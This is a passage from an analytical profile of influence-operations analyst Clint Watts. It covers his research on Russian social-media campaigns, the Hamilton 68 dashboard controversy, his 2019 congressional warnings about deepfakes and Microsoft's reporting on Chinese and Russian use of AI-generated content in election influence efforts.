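# Clint Watts on AI-enabled foreign influence operations and election deepfakes

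## Watts's early work on Russian influence and the Hamilton 68 dispute

Clint Watts is an American analyst of influence operations, which are organised efforts, often covert, by a state or its proxies to shape what a foreign audience believes, discusses or does. He studied Russian activity on social media before the 2016 US presidential election, warned Congress about deepfakes in June 2019, and later led the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state influence operations. Reporters and legislators cite him on AI and elections largely because he had watched these campaigns for years before generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt) came into wide use, so he could compare the new tools with the old ones.

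Watts's early work dealt with what the Soviets called "active measures," covert political action that included forgeries, front groups and planted stories. These methods predate deepfakes, which are audio or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

Watts graduated from West Point in 1995 and served as an infantry officer, then as an FBI special agent on a joint terrorism task force. He was also executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, and a consultant to the FBI. In 2011 he became a fellow of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia. He later founded Miburo, a firm that Microsoft bought. He came to the subject of Russia from counterterrorism, and told a senator at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, "I'm not the foremost Russian expert" (*Open Hearing*, 2017).

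### The 2016 account research

Watts's work on Russian influence grew out of his writing on Syria. In January 2014 he co-wrote an article about a Syrian rebel group, and accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary Europeans and Americans attacked him over his view of Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian president, whom Russia backed. He recalled in the statement that became The Daily Beast's *Russia's Info War on the U.S. Started in 2014* (2017) that their persistence and synchronised phrasing had seemed unnatural. Andrew Weisburd and J.M. Berger, two social-media analysts he knew from counterterrorism, had noticed similar behaviour. In April 2014 the three looked into a petition on the White House website to give Alaska back to Russia, which had drawn more than 39,000 signatures. They found that thousands of Russian-language bots (accounts run by software) had been tweeting links to it for weeks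 before journalists picked it up as a funny story.

Two days before the 2016 election, Weisburd, Watts and Berger (2016) reported in *Trolling for Trump* that they had monitored more than 7,000 accounts over 30 months. They described a division of labour in which "hecklers" harassed critics in packs, while "honeypots", posing as attractive women or political allies, befriended targets and sent them links. Hackers exploited the clicks, and stolen emails then gave the hecklers new material. The stories often started with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which the three called "white" sources, using Cold War terms. "Gray" sites, mostly conspiracy and leak sites, repeated the themes with or without Russian direction, and covert "black" accounts spread them further.

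The authors inferred from this that Russia was helping Donald Trump but not necessarily aiming to put him in office, since a divided electorate and a president without a clear mandate would serve Moscow well enough.

Their judgement of who was behind the operation rested mainly on timing and consistency. The accounts posted at about the same time as RT and Sputnik and repeated the same messages. This is good evidence that the accounts were aligned with Russian state media but weaker evidence that Russia controlled them, since a sincere fan of RT also repeats its messages within minutes. They partly acknowledged this by describing those spreading the material as a mix of Russian-controlled accounts, "useful idiots, and innocent bystanders". They gave no breakdown of the 7,000 accounts and published no list, so readers could not tell how many Russia ran.

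Later evidence bore out the central claim. US intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign, and Twitter later released data on more than 3,800 accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory" in St Petersburg. Neither confirms the three analysts' count.

### What Watts told the Senate in March 2017

On 30 March 2017, Watts gave senators an example of Russian active measures. On the evening of 30 July 2016, he said, RT and Sputnik simultaneously ran false stories that terrorists were overrunning the US air base at Incirlik in Turkey. Accounts that he and his colleagues had already tied to active measures began spreading the stories almost at once, and more than 4,000 tweets followed in the first 78 minutes. In reality, a small protest had gathered outside the gate, and the base had tightened security for a visit by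 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

He then explained the mechanics to Senator Mark Warner. A human operator argues with people one at a time while bots post the same story in bulk. The burst of posts pushes the story into a platform's list of trending topics, which journalists watch. One of the hashtags on the Incirlik story was "media". Once reporters respond, or even just look, real users start spreading the story themselves. To make the accounts convincing, operators can collect the profiles of people in, say, Wisconsin, find the most common words in them and build new profiles from those words. The English-language profiles in the Incirlik burst often used "God", "military", "Trump" and "conservative".

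Russian influence efforts worked in 2016, when Soviet attempts had mostly failed, partly because social media let Russia reach Americans without sending anyone across a border. The KGB had to put agents inside the United States, where American counterintelligence could watch them. In his written statement, Watts added that Russia picked close contests, started long before the vote, tested many messages and kept those that caught on, and used hacked material that most countries would not use. He told Senator James Lankford that active measures had also worked partly because Trump and his campaign had used them. On this account, bots start spreading a story and prominent Americans then carry it further. Watts gave the example of Paul Manafort, the campaign chairman, who had cited the false Incirlik story on CNN two weeks after it appeared.

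Watts wanted the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to run public websites rebutting false Russian claims, and the FBI to warn victims of hacking early enough for them to prepare. But he thought the most important steps lay outside government. He wanted news organisations to agree not to report stolen material that served a Russian campaign, and social-media companies to pay for an independent body, an "Information Consumer Reports", that would rate news outlets for accuracy and show the score beside each link like a nutrition label. His written statement called Facebook's tagging of false stories a noble effort that other companies should join, but in the hearing he predicted that any attempt to deem stories fake would fail and end in free-speech violations.

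In the statement, Watts also called the Russian effort the most effective influence campaign in world history, a claim that went well beyond his data. The Incirlik figures measure speed and coordination, not how many Americans saw the story, believed it or voted differently. He was more careful about Brexit, telling senators that he could not prove Russian influence one way or the other. Columbia Journalism Review later quoted researchers who had studied Russian activity on Twitter in 2016 and suggested that its largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded.

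### *Messing with the Enemy*

Watts combined his work on terrorism and Russia in a book, *Messing with the Enemy* (2018). It opens with his Twitter exchanges with Omar Hammami, an American-born member of the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab. Morgan writes in *Trolling the Truth*, a review for Watts's former graduate school, that Watts talked to such people directly to understand how they thought. In the book, Watts describes how quickly jihadists adopted new media. Bin Laden relied on print and tapes, al-Qaeda in Iraq on web forums and online video, and ISIS on several social platforms at once, along with its own apps. Watts presents Russia as exploiting the same openings with more resources.

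The book's main idea about audiences is the "preference bubble". People online choose sources and friends who match their tastes, and the platforms feed them more of the same, until a group treats its preferences as facts. Anyone who can imitate the group then has a way to influence it, because members trust messages from people who look like them. Watts calls the next stage "social inception", in which a hidden elite uses technology companies' data on people's purchases, posts and searches to steer a crowd toward choices the crowd thinks are its own. Hayward's *Book Review* for the Australian Army highlights a related passage on algorithms that find vulnerable people and keep feeding them extremist material. The reviews describe profiling and automation, the closest they come to AI, but don't mention faked audio or video.

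*Surviving Russophobia*, a review in Law & Liberty, accepts the facts about Russian activity but doubts that they mattered much. Watts notes that Russia spent more than $100,000 on Facebook advertisements in 2016; the Trump and Clinton campaigns spent more than $80 million. Watts also relies on the narrow margins in Wisconsin and Michigan, but the review points out that almost anything could count as decisive in an election that close. The objection is fair because Watts had shown that the operation was real and had a plausible mechanism, but he had no measurement of its effect.

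### How Hamilton 68 worked

By the time the book came out, Watts's most widely used work was Hamilton 68, a public web dashboard that he and Berger had helped to create. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched it on 2 August 2017 to give early warning of Russian campaigns. It tracked about 600 Twitter accounts in near real time and showed the hashtags, topics and links they had used most in the previous 48 hours, and those rising fastest.

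The German Marshall Fund's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes how the team chose the accounts. It began with three groups:

- users at the centre of disinformation campaigns that ran in step with RT and Sputnik
- openly pro-Russian users and the network of followers around them
- accounts that appeared to use automation to boost others in Russian influence networks

Each group led to a network of thousands of accounts. The team then scored every account on how much others in its network interacted with it, how much it interacted with them, and how concentrated its ties were within the network. The team put the high scorers on the list, then reviewed it by hand to remove noise.

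These scores measure how closely an account resembles the accounts the team started from, not where its owner lives or who pays them. An American retiree who spent all day retweeting pro-Russian users could score as high as an employee of the Internet Research Agency. The Alliance said its list included people influenced by Russian messaging who "may or may not understand themselves" to be part of a pro-Russian network.

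The Alliance believed the list was "at least 98 percent accurate", meaning that up to 12 of the 600 accounts might not belong. It counted an account as correctly listed if it was relevant to Russian influence, a category broad enough to include the retiree. The two papers it cited for tests of the scoring method were about extremist networks, in one case ISIS supporters on Twitter, not Russian influence.

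The Alliance kept the list secret, arguing that operators would abandon any accounts it exposed, leaving the dashboard unable to track them. It was also unwilling to publicly accuse even one person wrongly.

Reporters quickly took up the dashboard because it gave them a new number every day. Wired calculated that 16 percent of the articles the accounts shared between 9 and 31 December 2017 concerned the "deep state"; the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in Wired on Trolls* (2018) reproduces the passage. Senator Lankford and the New York Times had already pointed to Russian accounts in the dispute over protests at American football games, and Truthdig's *McCarthyism Inc* complained that the Times had cited the Alliance. The best-known case came in January 2018 with the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo, which demanded the publication of a Republican memo critical of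 the FBI's Russia investigation.

The dashboard could not support such stories. The Alliance could not say what share of the content came from Russian operations rather than from other people. The dashboard also did not compare its accounts with the rest of Twitter, so a hashtag could top the chart even if the accounts on the list contributed almost nothing to its spread. About six months after the launch, the Alliance explained these limits in the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, adding that the site did not "track bots" and that some of the accounts belonged to real users.

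Watts had to correct an impression about bots that he had helped to create. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Cited by the New York Times* (2017) records that he told the newspaper in September 2017 that Facebook and Twitter suffered from a "bot cancer". By February 2018 he was telling a reporter, "I'm not convinced on this bot thing." He said that the accounts were not all in Russia and that he did not think Russia commanded them all; some belonged to people who were sincerely passionate about promoting Russia. He described Senate staff members panicking over something on the dashboard that they had not understood. He also thought that a single post by Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, did far more than a bot repeating Assange's material.

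### Twitter's review and the Alliance's reply

The dashboard had to request data from Twitter account by account, so in late 2017 Twitter staff used those requests to rebuild the list of accounts it tracked. Their findings did not become public until 27 January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published *Move Over, Jayson Blair* in Racket News, based on internal company documents.

The rebuilt list had 644 accounts. Only 36 of them had registered in Russia, many of those with links to RT, and 86 percent used English. Staff judged that most belonged to "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that the list was "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots" overall. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, thought the selection was arbitrary and tilted toward Trump supporters, so almost any conclusion drawn from it would cast ordinary conservative conversation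 as Russian. Taibbi found people on the list and told them they were on it. None had known, so none had been able to object. They included Joe Lauria, the editor of the left-leaning site Consortium News, and a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution.

Two of those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a Russian operator posing as an American would write in English and would be unlikely to register from Moscow. The Internet Research Agency's best-known account, for example, claimed to speak for Tennessee Republicans. The staff's judgement that most of the users were genuine is much more damaging, and so are the interviews. Taibbi's charge of deliberate fraud is less plausible, because the Alliance had disclosed in 2017 that the list included people with no connection to the Russian government. But the website's own summary was far less careful than that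 disclosure, and reporters repeated its claim that analysis had "linked 600 Twitter accounts to Russian influence activities online".

The Alliance for Securing Democracy published its *Fact Sheet* within a day of the article. Taibbi replied in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that he had asked for comment beforehand and received none. The Alliance argued that it had never called all the accounts bots or Russians, that it had repeatedly corrected reporters, and that real Americans belonged on a list of accounts that amplified Russian messages, knowingly or not. It had a good point about #ReleaseTheMemo, because Twitter's later data showed more than 5,000 uses of the hashtag by accounts that the company had tied to foreign operations. The Alliance also said that Russian-linked accounts had probably made up a "very, very small percentage" of the total, which is hard to reconcile with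 the headlines.

Other parts of the reply were hard to reconcile with what the Alliance had published earlier. It now wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", although in 2017 it had cited a manual review of the final list as one basis for the 98 percent figure. The review may have been a skim for obvious errors, but a skim could not support so precise a number. The Alliance also wrote that the top hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria almost every day. But its own report on the first year, the German Marshall Fund's *A View from the Digital Trenches*, had found that such subjects were rarely the most discussed on a given day and rose to the top only over months. The same report noted that most of the accounts targeted conservative supporters of the president, which is close to Roth's complaint.

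The Alliance had serious reasons for keeping its list of accounts secret, but the secrecy meant that only Twitter could check these claims, including the 98 percent figure, while the dashboard ran. A journalist with the list could have looked into 50 random accounts in an afternoon and seen that "Russian-linked" covered a lot of Americans. Twitter chose not to publish. Roth wanted to give the Alliance an ultimatum, "you release the list or we do", but colleagues who feared a public fight urged caution.

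The Alliance closed Hamilton 68 in December 2018. Its successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only outlets and accounts that the Alliance can attribute directly to the Russian, Chinese or Iranian governments. Anyone can check these sources, but they don't include the covert accounts that Watts and his colleagues set out to find in 2014.

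## The 2019 warning to Congress about deepfakes

Two years after his Senate testimony on Russian trolls, Watts returned to Congress to talk about faked recordings. He was one of four witnesses at the House Intelligence Committee hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), which Adam Schiff, the committee's Democratic chairman, held on 13 June because of concerns about the 2020 presidential election. Shortly before the hearing, someone had slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, without using AI, so that she seemed drunk. The video was the obvious example for the hearing and drew millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and limited its spread.

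Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI company OpenAI, told the committee that AI was "an accelerant" to an older problem. David Doermann had run a programme on detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said he could check a single video with high confidence in 15 or 20 minutes, but that nobody could yet do this for everything on a platform. Danielle Citron, a law professor, warned of the "liar's dividend", which lets a guilty person dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake once people know that deepfakes exist. She left elections and national security largely to Watts.

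### What Watts predicted

Watts (2019), in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, his written statement for the hearing, made six main predictions:

- Russia would keep trying to acquire the tools for synthetic media and would use them against its adversaries, and China might outpace it.
- These two states, other authoritarian governments and their proxies would probably use deepfakes to discredit dissidents and foreign critics, to stir up fear and conflict inside Western democracies, and to distort what Americans and their allies took to be real.
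- False audio and video would be extremely hard to refute once people believed it.
- Deepfakes might soon bring crowds out under false pretences and set off violence.
- American diplomats and troops overseas would be prime targets.
- The greatest threat might come from inside the United States, and from private actors, not states.

None of these predictions has a date. The first two are the easiest to check, because investigators can catch a state making or spreading a deepfake. Testing the claim about violence requires a case in which people acted because of the fake and would not have acted on a plain rumour. Testing the last one requires a count of domestic and foreign fakes, and even that might not prove him wrong, because he said only "may". He was more specific when members questioned him. He was "very worried" about a fake video showing voting systems broken down on election day 2020,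 and he thought that people who could no longer tell fact from fiction would drift into political apathy over the next 10 to 15 years.

Watts's evidence was mostly precedents. Soviet forgers had spread the story that the United States created AIDS, someone had circulated a doctored sex tape to smear an American diplomat in Russia in 2009, and China had unveiled an AI news presenter. False rumours on WhatsApp had led to violence in India. On the morning he testified, the Associated Press had reported on a LinkedIn profile with a computer-generated face, apparently the work of spies. These cases show a motive for deception and a habit of it, but none involved a state using a deepfake to deceive the public.

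Watts also argued that fake footage could have greatly increased the damage done by the crowds at the US embassy in Cairo and the consulate in Benghazi, and by the 2016 rumours about the Incirlik air base. He may be right, but the Incirlik rumours spread quickly without any, so they also show how little a propagandist needs to spread a story.

Citron gave the best evidence at the hearing, the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In April 2018, after Ayyub published a provocative article, a deepfake sex video of her spread across India, along with her home address and rape threats. She withdrew from online platforms for several months. The deepfake had silenced a critic, which Watts expected states to try to do, but Citron described the attackers as a kind of online mob and did not blame a government.

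### Advanced persistent manipulators

In an essay that the Alliance for Securing Democracy published in February 2019, Watts had already explained why he expected trouble from private actors. He adapted the computer security term "advanced persistent threat," which means a well-funded hacking group that breaks into a network and stays there undetected. His "advanced persistent manipulator" is the social-media equivalent, a state or private actor with the money and talent to run influence campaigns over a long period and on many platforms, even after its accounts are closed. In a one-page definition, *Advanced Persistent Manipulators (APM)*, Watts (2019) adds that such actors mine users' data to study their audience, and know the platforms' rules and operate within them.

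The essay ranks these actors by resources. Activists and extremists depend on volunteers, while states such as Russia and Iran can pay for hackers, news outlets and troll farms. Some political campaigns have more money than some states. Watts expected the very rich to be the "most devastating" because they could buy or rent AI, advanced bots and deepfakes. His *Five Generations of Online Manipulation* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2019), written a month later, presents the same idea as a history that runs from hackers, extremists and Russia to firms selling "trolling-as-a-service" to anyone who could afford it.

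It was reasonable to expect these methods to spread once they were for sale. The term is less useful, because it covers too much. A rich, patient organisation that is active on every platform, good with data and careful to obey the rules could be a troll farm or a competent presidential campaign. The obvious difference is deception, but the one-page definition refers to an "information attack" without requiring deception.

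The essay also said that analysts would identify manipulators by their sustained, coordinated behaviour in pursuit of a goal, since technical traces alone would not be enough. This method has the same weakness as his 2016 account research, and he seems to have recognised this by June. He told Representative Will Hurd that platforms should police methods and leave identifying the actors to the US government, because only the government had the tools to do it.

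### The six recommendations and what became of them

Watts's first recommendation was a law forbidding US officials, elected representatives and agencies to create or distribute false or manipulated content. He wanted the government to be a source of facts that both sides could argue from. There was some reason to worry about agencies as well as politicians. DiResta (2026) recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated covert influence operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

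He also asked for digital signatures that would record when and where content originated, because he believed rebuttals have to be fast. In Iraq, he said, American teams had rushed out with cameras to disprove fake al-Qaeda propaganda, and the air force should have been able to turn on its cameras at Incirlik in the same way. Representative Jim Himes pointed out that anyone able to fake an attack on a base could also fake footage from its cameras. Watts replied that the footage would need a signature that reporters could verify.

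Industry has since built something close to this. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes a technical standard for attaching signed data to a file to record where, when and how it was made. A newsroom can use this data to check that footage came from a particular source and that nobody has altered it since. The standard would have helped much less with the Pelosi video. A clip with no signature may be fake or may come from a device that doesn't sign its files, and a screen recording doesn't copy the original's signed data.

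Watts recommended that platforms agree on standards of accountability, because manipulators move to whichever site is laxest, and that they label synthetic content consistently. Citron thought the Pelosi video should have come down. Watts did not want platforms to remove every altered video, and mentioned The Onion, a satirical newspaper, which had doctored photographs of Joe Biden to show him waxing a car outside the White House. Instead, he proposed that platforms prioritize which posts to review. If a post went from, say, 4,000 shares to 16,000 within minutes, a person should look at it and add a label or some context. Posts that might cause violence would also get priority. So would "anything related to elected officials", which platforms should pull down while they checked it, although read literally, this rule would have covered the Onion's photographs too.

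On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies at the Munich Security Conference signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It was the nearest thing to the common standard Watts wanted, and Microsoft, where he was by then working, signed it. The companies promised to work on detection, provenance and labels and to tell the public what they were doing. They did not promise to remove deepfakes, and the accord had no penalties. Some labels followed; in May 2024, for example, TikTok began to read provenance data and label AI-made uploads automatically.

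The platforms have since cut back on the human reviewers that his triage depended on. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that they had scaled back professional fact-checking and trust and safety teams in favour of crowd-sourced and automated systems, and had disclosed little about how far AI had replaced human oversight. The institute called this approach "an untested proposition" for a fast-moving election.

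At the hearing, Watts said his fifth recommendation was the most pressing. Under it, the government would track adversaries able to use deepfakes, and the Defense and State departments would have plans ready for smear campaigns and for violence that a fake might set off abroad. Schiff asked what the United States should do if Russia released a deepfake of Biden. Watts said it should refute the video, consider offensive cyber operations and impose sanctions, including on individuals, so that skilled hackers and propagandists would hesitate to work for a troll farm.

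The government has lost much of its capacity for this work. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), the FBI closed its task force on foreign influence early in the second Trump administration, and the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and gave many of its duties to other offices. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly lost more than a dozen people who had monitored foreign disinformation about elections.

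The administration's defenders see some of this work as censorship. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, has said that the Global Engagement Center took part in "censorship-by-proxy" in 2020. DiResta helped run the research partnership that Rogers accused of being the proxy. She answers that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips and did not ask for anyone's removal in any of them. She has a stake in the argument, but she links to the full documents.

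Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts just before the midterms, but that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, reported that Himes and Senator Mark Warner had better access to intelligence under the new director, Jay Clayton. So the intelligence collection that Watts asked for continues, and the damage is mainly to the warning channels that would let anyone respond quickly.

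Watts's last recommendation was public education, which he thought might be the best protection. He worried more about older people who had come to social media late than about the young, and he suggested simple prompts about where an outlet is based and who wrote the article. Citron pointed out that it is difficult to teach people to doubt what they see without giving liars a ready excuse.

### The argument for cheap fakes

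Many specialists thought in 2019 that Congress was worrying about the wrong thing. Two months after the hearing, Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) reported that security experts thought deepfakes offered propagandists little advantage over simpler disinformation. Dupuy and Ortutay made a similar point about the 2020 election in their Associated Press article *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but 'dumbfakes' may be worse*.

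Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard-MIT initiative on the ethics of AI, made this argument in the most detail. In *Deepfakes*, a paper for a NATO research centre, Hwang (2020) weighed the costs and benefits of using deepfakes rather than simpler fakes. A good deepfake needed data, skilled people and as many as eight processors costing a few thousand dollars each. A propagandist could slow down a video or put a false caption on an old picture for almost nothing. Someone had already captioned a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman as showing Representative Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982. Hwang worried that deepfakes were distracting people from the deeper problems of online disinformation.

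He added in NPR's *Why Fake Video, Audio May Not Be As Powerful In Spreading Disinformation* that a government could easily afford the roughly $10,000 a realistic video would cost, but that detection software might expose it before it had any effect. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, went further in the same report and called deepfakes "the dog that never barked". He thought people had heard so many warnings about deepfakes that the fakes had lost their power to shock. If he was right, Watts's sixth recommendation had already worked. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed that the danger had passed.

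Watts listed what adversaries could do and would like to do, but Hwang asked the better question of what they would choose to do with a limited budget. Hwang's answer, though, depended on conditions that he expected to change. He wrote that apps would make deepfakes easy for amateurs, and he acknowledged that detectors often failed on fakes unlike the ones they had learned from. Doermann had warned the committee that forgers would learn to cover their traces. The cost has since fallen sharply. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, describes AI as a cheaper way for foreign operatives to make and spread deceptive messages. Daepp (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, found AI useful for working across languages and for evading both human and automated detection. If crude fakes still do better, the reason must be something other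 than price.

Watts's view was closer to Hwang's than his written statement suggests. Near the end of the hearing, he told Representative Joaquin Castro that foreign adversaries would look for "organic American content" that suited them, amplify it and feed it back to Americans. A state that does this can use forgeries made by others instead of making its own.

### The 2020 article with Hwang

In September 2020, less than two months before the election, Watts and Hwang wrote about deepfakes together in the Washington Post. Hwang described the subject on Twitter as "the pre/post-election day balance of sophistication in faked media". According to Democracy Digest, they made three proposals. Universities, platforms and civil society groups would run a system to warn the public of coordinated campaigns. Librarians, local journalists and community organisations would act as "disinformation field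 medics", watching for hoaxes in their own regions and answering them quickly. Platforms would warn influencers with large followings before they spread fakes, and suspend or ban those who kept doing it.

Watts had been asking for fast rebuttals since 2017, and the siren resembles Hamilton 68. It would also require someone to decide which campaigns are coordinated and show the public why.

Watts's view of the remedy had changed. In 2019 he had emphasized signatures, labels and federal response plans. The article called disinformation a human problem at its core, said that detection algorithms would not "save the day", and gave the main jobs to people outside the federal government. None of its three proposals involved authenticating a file. Watts still believed that deepfakes could harm American democracy, and Hwang had moved closer to that view. In a report that July, Hwang had concluded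 that custom-made deepfakes from skilled actors would become the greater threat over time.

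## What Microsoft reported on Chinese, Russian and Iranian use of AI

From 2022 Watts ran a team that could test Hwang's forecast. Microsoft completed its purchase of Miburo on 1 July 2022 and put the firm's analysts in its Customer Security and Trust organisation, alongside the people who already tracked state hackers. Watts became general manager of the new team, which was first called the Digital Threat Analysis Center. The Milken Institute's 2023 biography, *Clint Watts*, uses that name.

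It is unclear whether Watts still leads MTAC in late 2026. The Council of Europe's undated biography, *Clint Watts*, lists him as general manager, but his last signed post on Microsoft's policy blog is from 23 October 2024.

### How MTAC identifies an operation

Watts explained the method in GZERO Media's *Foreign Influence, Cyberspace, and Geopolitics* (2023), a podcast made in partnership with Microsoft. He had 28 people who between them spoke 13 languages, and he compared them to a newspaper staff. Each analyst covers a beat, such as Russian influence in Africa, and follows the local conversation until something looks out of place. Small teams then combine language skills with data science and cybersecurity to work out who is responsible. They use three main kinds of evidence:

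- **Behaviour.** Operators use phrases out of context, and batches of accounts change the subject together, from Venezuela one day to Cuba the next. In 2014 the best technical clue was the clock, because supposed Americans were discussing Syria at two in the morning.
- **Infrastructure.** In one investigation, more than 30 websites that looked local to their readers ran from the same three IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and carried content from Beijing.
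- **Hacks matched to leaks.** Microsoft's hacking specialists see who broke into a politician's account, and MTAC sees where the stolen material comes out. Watts said the first person to leak it is usually "in bed with the hacker".

A shared server is better evidence of control than the timing Watts relied on in 2016, because a sincere fan of RT has no reason to share a server with 30 imitation local news sites. But unrelated websites often share an address because they use the same hosting company, so a shared address is much stronger evidence when the content also matches.

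MTAC groups the activity it finds into "actors". Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025) defines an actor as a set of activities that use the same techniques and infrastructure to send a consistent message to a particular audience. The analysts rarely encounter a new actor. During the 2024 election, they could be "quite sure" within minutes who had made a piece of content, because operators repeat what works. That is plausible, but a good imitator could fool analysts who judge by style that quickly.

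Microsoft's names for these groups show how far it has got in identifying them. It gives a new or developing cluster of activity a temporary name, "Storm" followed by a four-digit number. According to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like 'Pistachio Tempest'*, it keeps that name until it is highly confident of the group's origin or identity, then assigns a permanent one, which for influence operations ends in "Flood". During 2024, Storm-1376 became Taizi Flood and Storm-1841 became Volga Flood. A Storm number doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft is unsure of the group's country, since it called Storm-1516 Russian throughout the election while keeping the number.

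MTAC's reports usually name the country, sometimes the agency behind a group, and a few of its websites. They include screenshots and view counts for selected posts, and occasionally a level of confidence, but not full lists of accounts, the IP addresses or the records that tie a hack to a leak. Watts said customers' privacy was a serious consideration in this work. An outsider can visit a named site, look up its registration date and compare its articles with the originals, but can't repeat the hosting check on sites that MTAC doesn't name, work out how often MTAC is wrong, or tell whether the posts with view counts are typical.

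Confirmation from someone with separate evidence is therefore very important. The US government confirmed several findings in 2024, but *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that industry was getting less federal help before the 2026 midterms.

### China

On 7 September 2023 Watts announced that China could now automatically generate images for operations that imitated American voters across the political spectrum. The images Microsoft had seen dealt with subjects such as gun violence or denigrated American politicians and symbols. They were more eye-catching than the awkward drawings and stock-photo collages of earlier campaigns. Watts did not suggest that AI was also choosing the subjects or running the accounts.

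Watts wrote that the image generators "learn to improve" their pictures over time, which makes them sound more independent than they are. A diffusion model, the type he had in mind, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the picture matches the prompt. The model improves when someone retrains it, not with each picture it makes.

The same announcement described a much larger effort that relied on people. More than 230 employees and affiliates of Chinese state media were posing as independent influencers, in at least 40 languages, with a combined following of at least 103 million. That total counts people twice if they follow two of the influencers, and followers don't see every post. Still, Watts gave no audience figure for the AI images.

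Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, published in April 2024, dealt mainly with Storm-1376, a network linked to the Chinese Communist Party and better known as Spamouflage. The network operated in 58 languages on more than 175 websites. When wildfires burned on Maui in August 2023, it claimed within days that the US government had started them to test a "weather weapon". It posted the story in at least 31 languages and illustrated it with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses.

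Since at least February 2023, Storm-1376 had also used AI-generated news anchors, which it made with CapCut, a video tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The anchors appeared in videos about Taiwanese officials, and in Mandarin and English videos that blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar.

One case closely matched a prediction Watts had made to Congress in 2019, that authoritarian states would use deepfakes against dissidents. Canada's government and other researchers had found videos that used AI and the likeness of a Chinese dissident living in Canada, who appeared to make inflammatory remarks about the Canadian government. The videos were part of a campaign that also harassed members of parliament on their own social media accounts.

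On 13 January 2024, the day Taiwan voted, Storm-1376 posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate for president. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. A forged letter with the same endorsement had circulated a few days earlier, and Taiwanese fact-checkers had debunked it. YouTube acted before many people heard the recordings. Microsoft thought the voice was "likely AI generated, as Gou made no such statement", but this shows only that the recordings were false, and a human impressionist could also have made them.

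Watts wrote in Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* that Taiwan's election was the first in which the company had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign vote, though earlier cases may have escaped its notice. Storm-1376 also produced AI-generated memes that counted down the days until voters could remove the governing Democratic Progressive Party, whose candidate, William Lai, went on to win. The memes used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan.

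Microsoft reported these efforts under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)", and Watts saw "little evidence" that they had changed opinions. He thought the content was unlikely to affect election results but might become more effective. MTAC published no surveys of what audiences believed, so its conclusion rests on how little they responded.

Watts went further than his analysts on another finding. They had moderate confidence that China ran a small but growing set of accounts posing as Americans, some of which asked followers whether they supported a candidate or a policy. The analysts thought the questions might be meant to attract engagement or possibly to learn about American politics. In his post for the general public, which reporters were more likely to read, Watts wrote that the questions showed "a deliberate effort" to find out what divides American voters.

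Later in 2024, the most successful Chinese group, Storm-1852, relied on attentive human operators. It replied to comments, polled its followers and posted short videos criticising Joe Biden's administration, some of which drew hundreds of thousands of views. Microsoft reported in *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) that within four or five hours of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the group released videos cut from news footage. By contrast, Spamouflage's campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn, a critic of Beijing, got virtually no response from real users.

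### Russia

Russian groups used AI less than Chinese ones and reached more people. In *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (April 2024), Microsoft's MTAC reported that at least 70 Russia-affiliated "activity sets" were spreading messages about Ukraine. The number shows that many outlets and groups covered the same subject, but it doesn't measure how many Americans paid attention. The most prolific groups had ties to Russia's Presidential Administration, whereas in 2016 the intelligence services and the Internet Research Agency carried out most of the influence operations.

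Storm-1516 became the most important of these groups. According to Microsoft, it moved a false story from Russia to American readers in four steps:

1. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist makes an accusation in a video, and the group uploads it to a channel created for the purpose.
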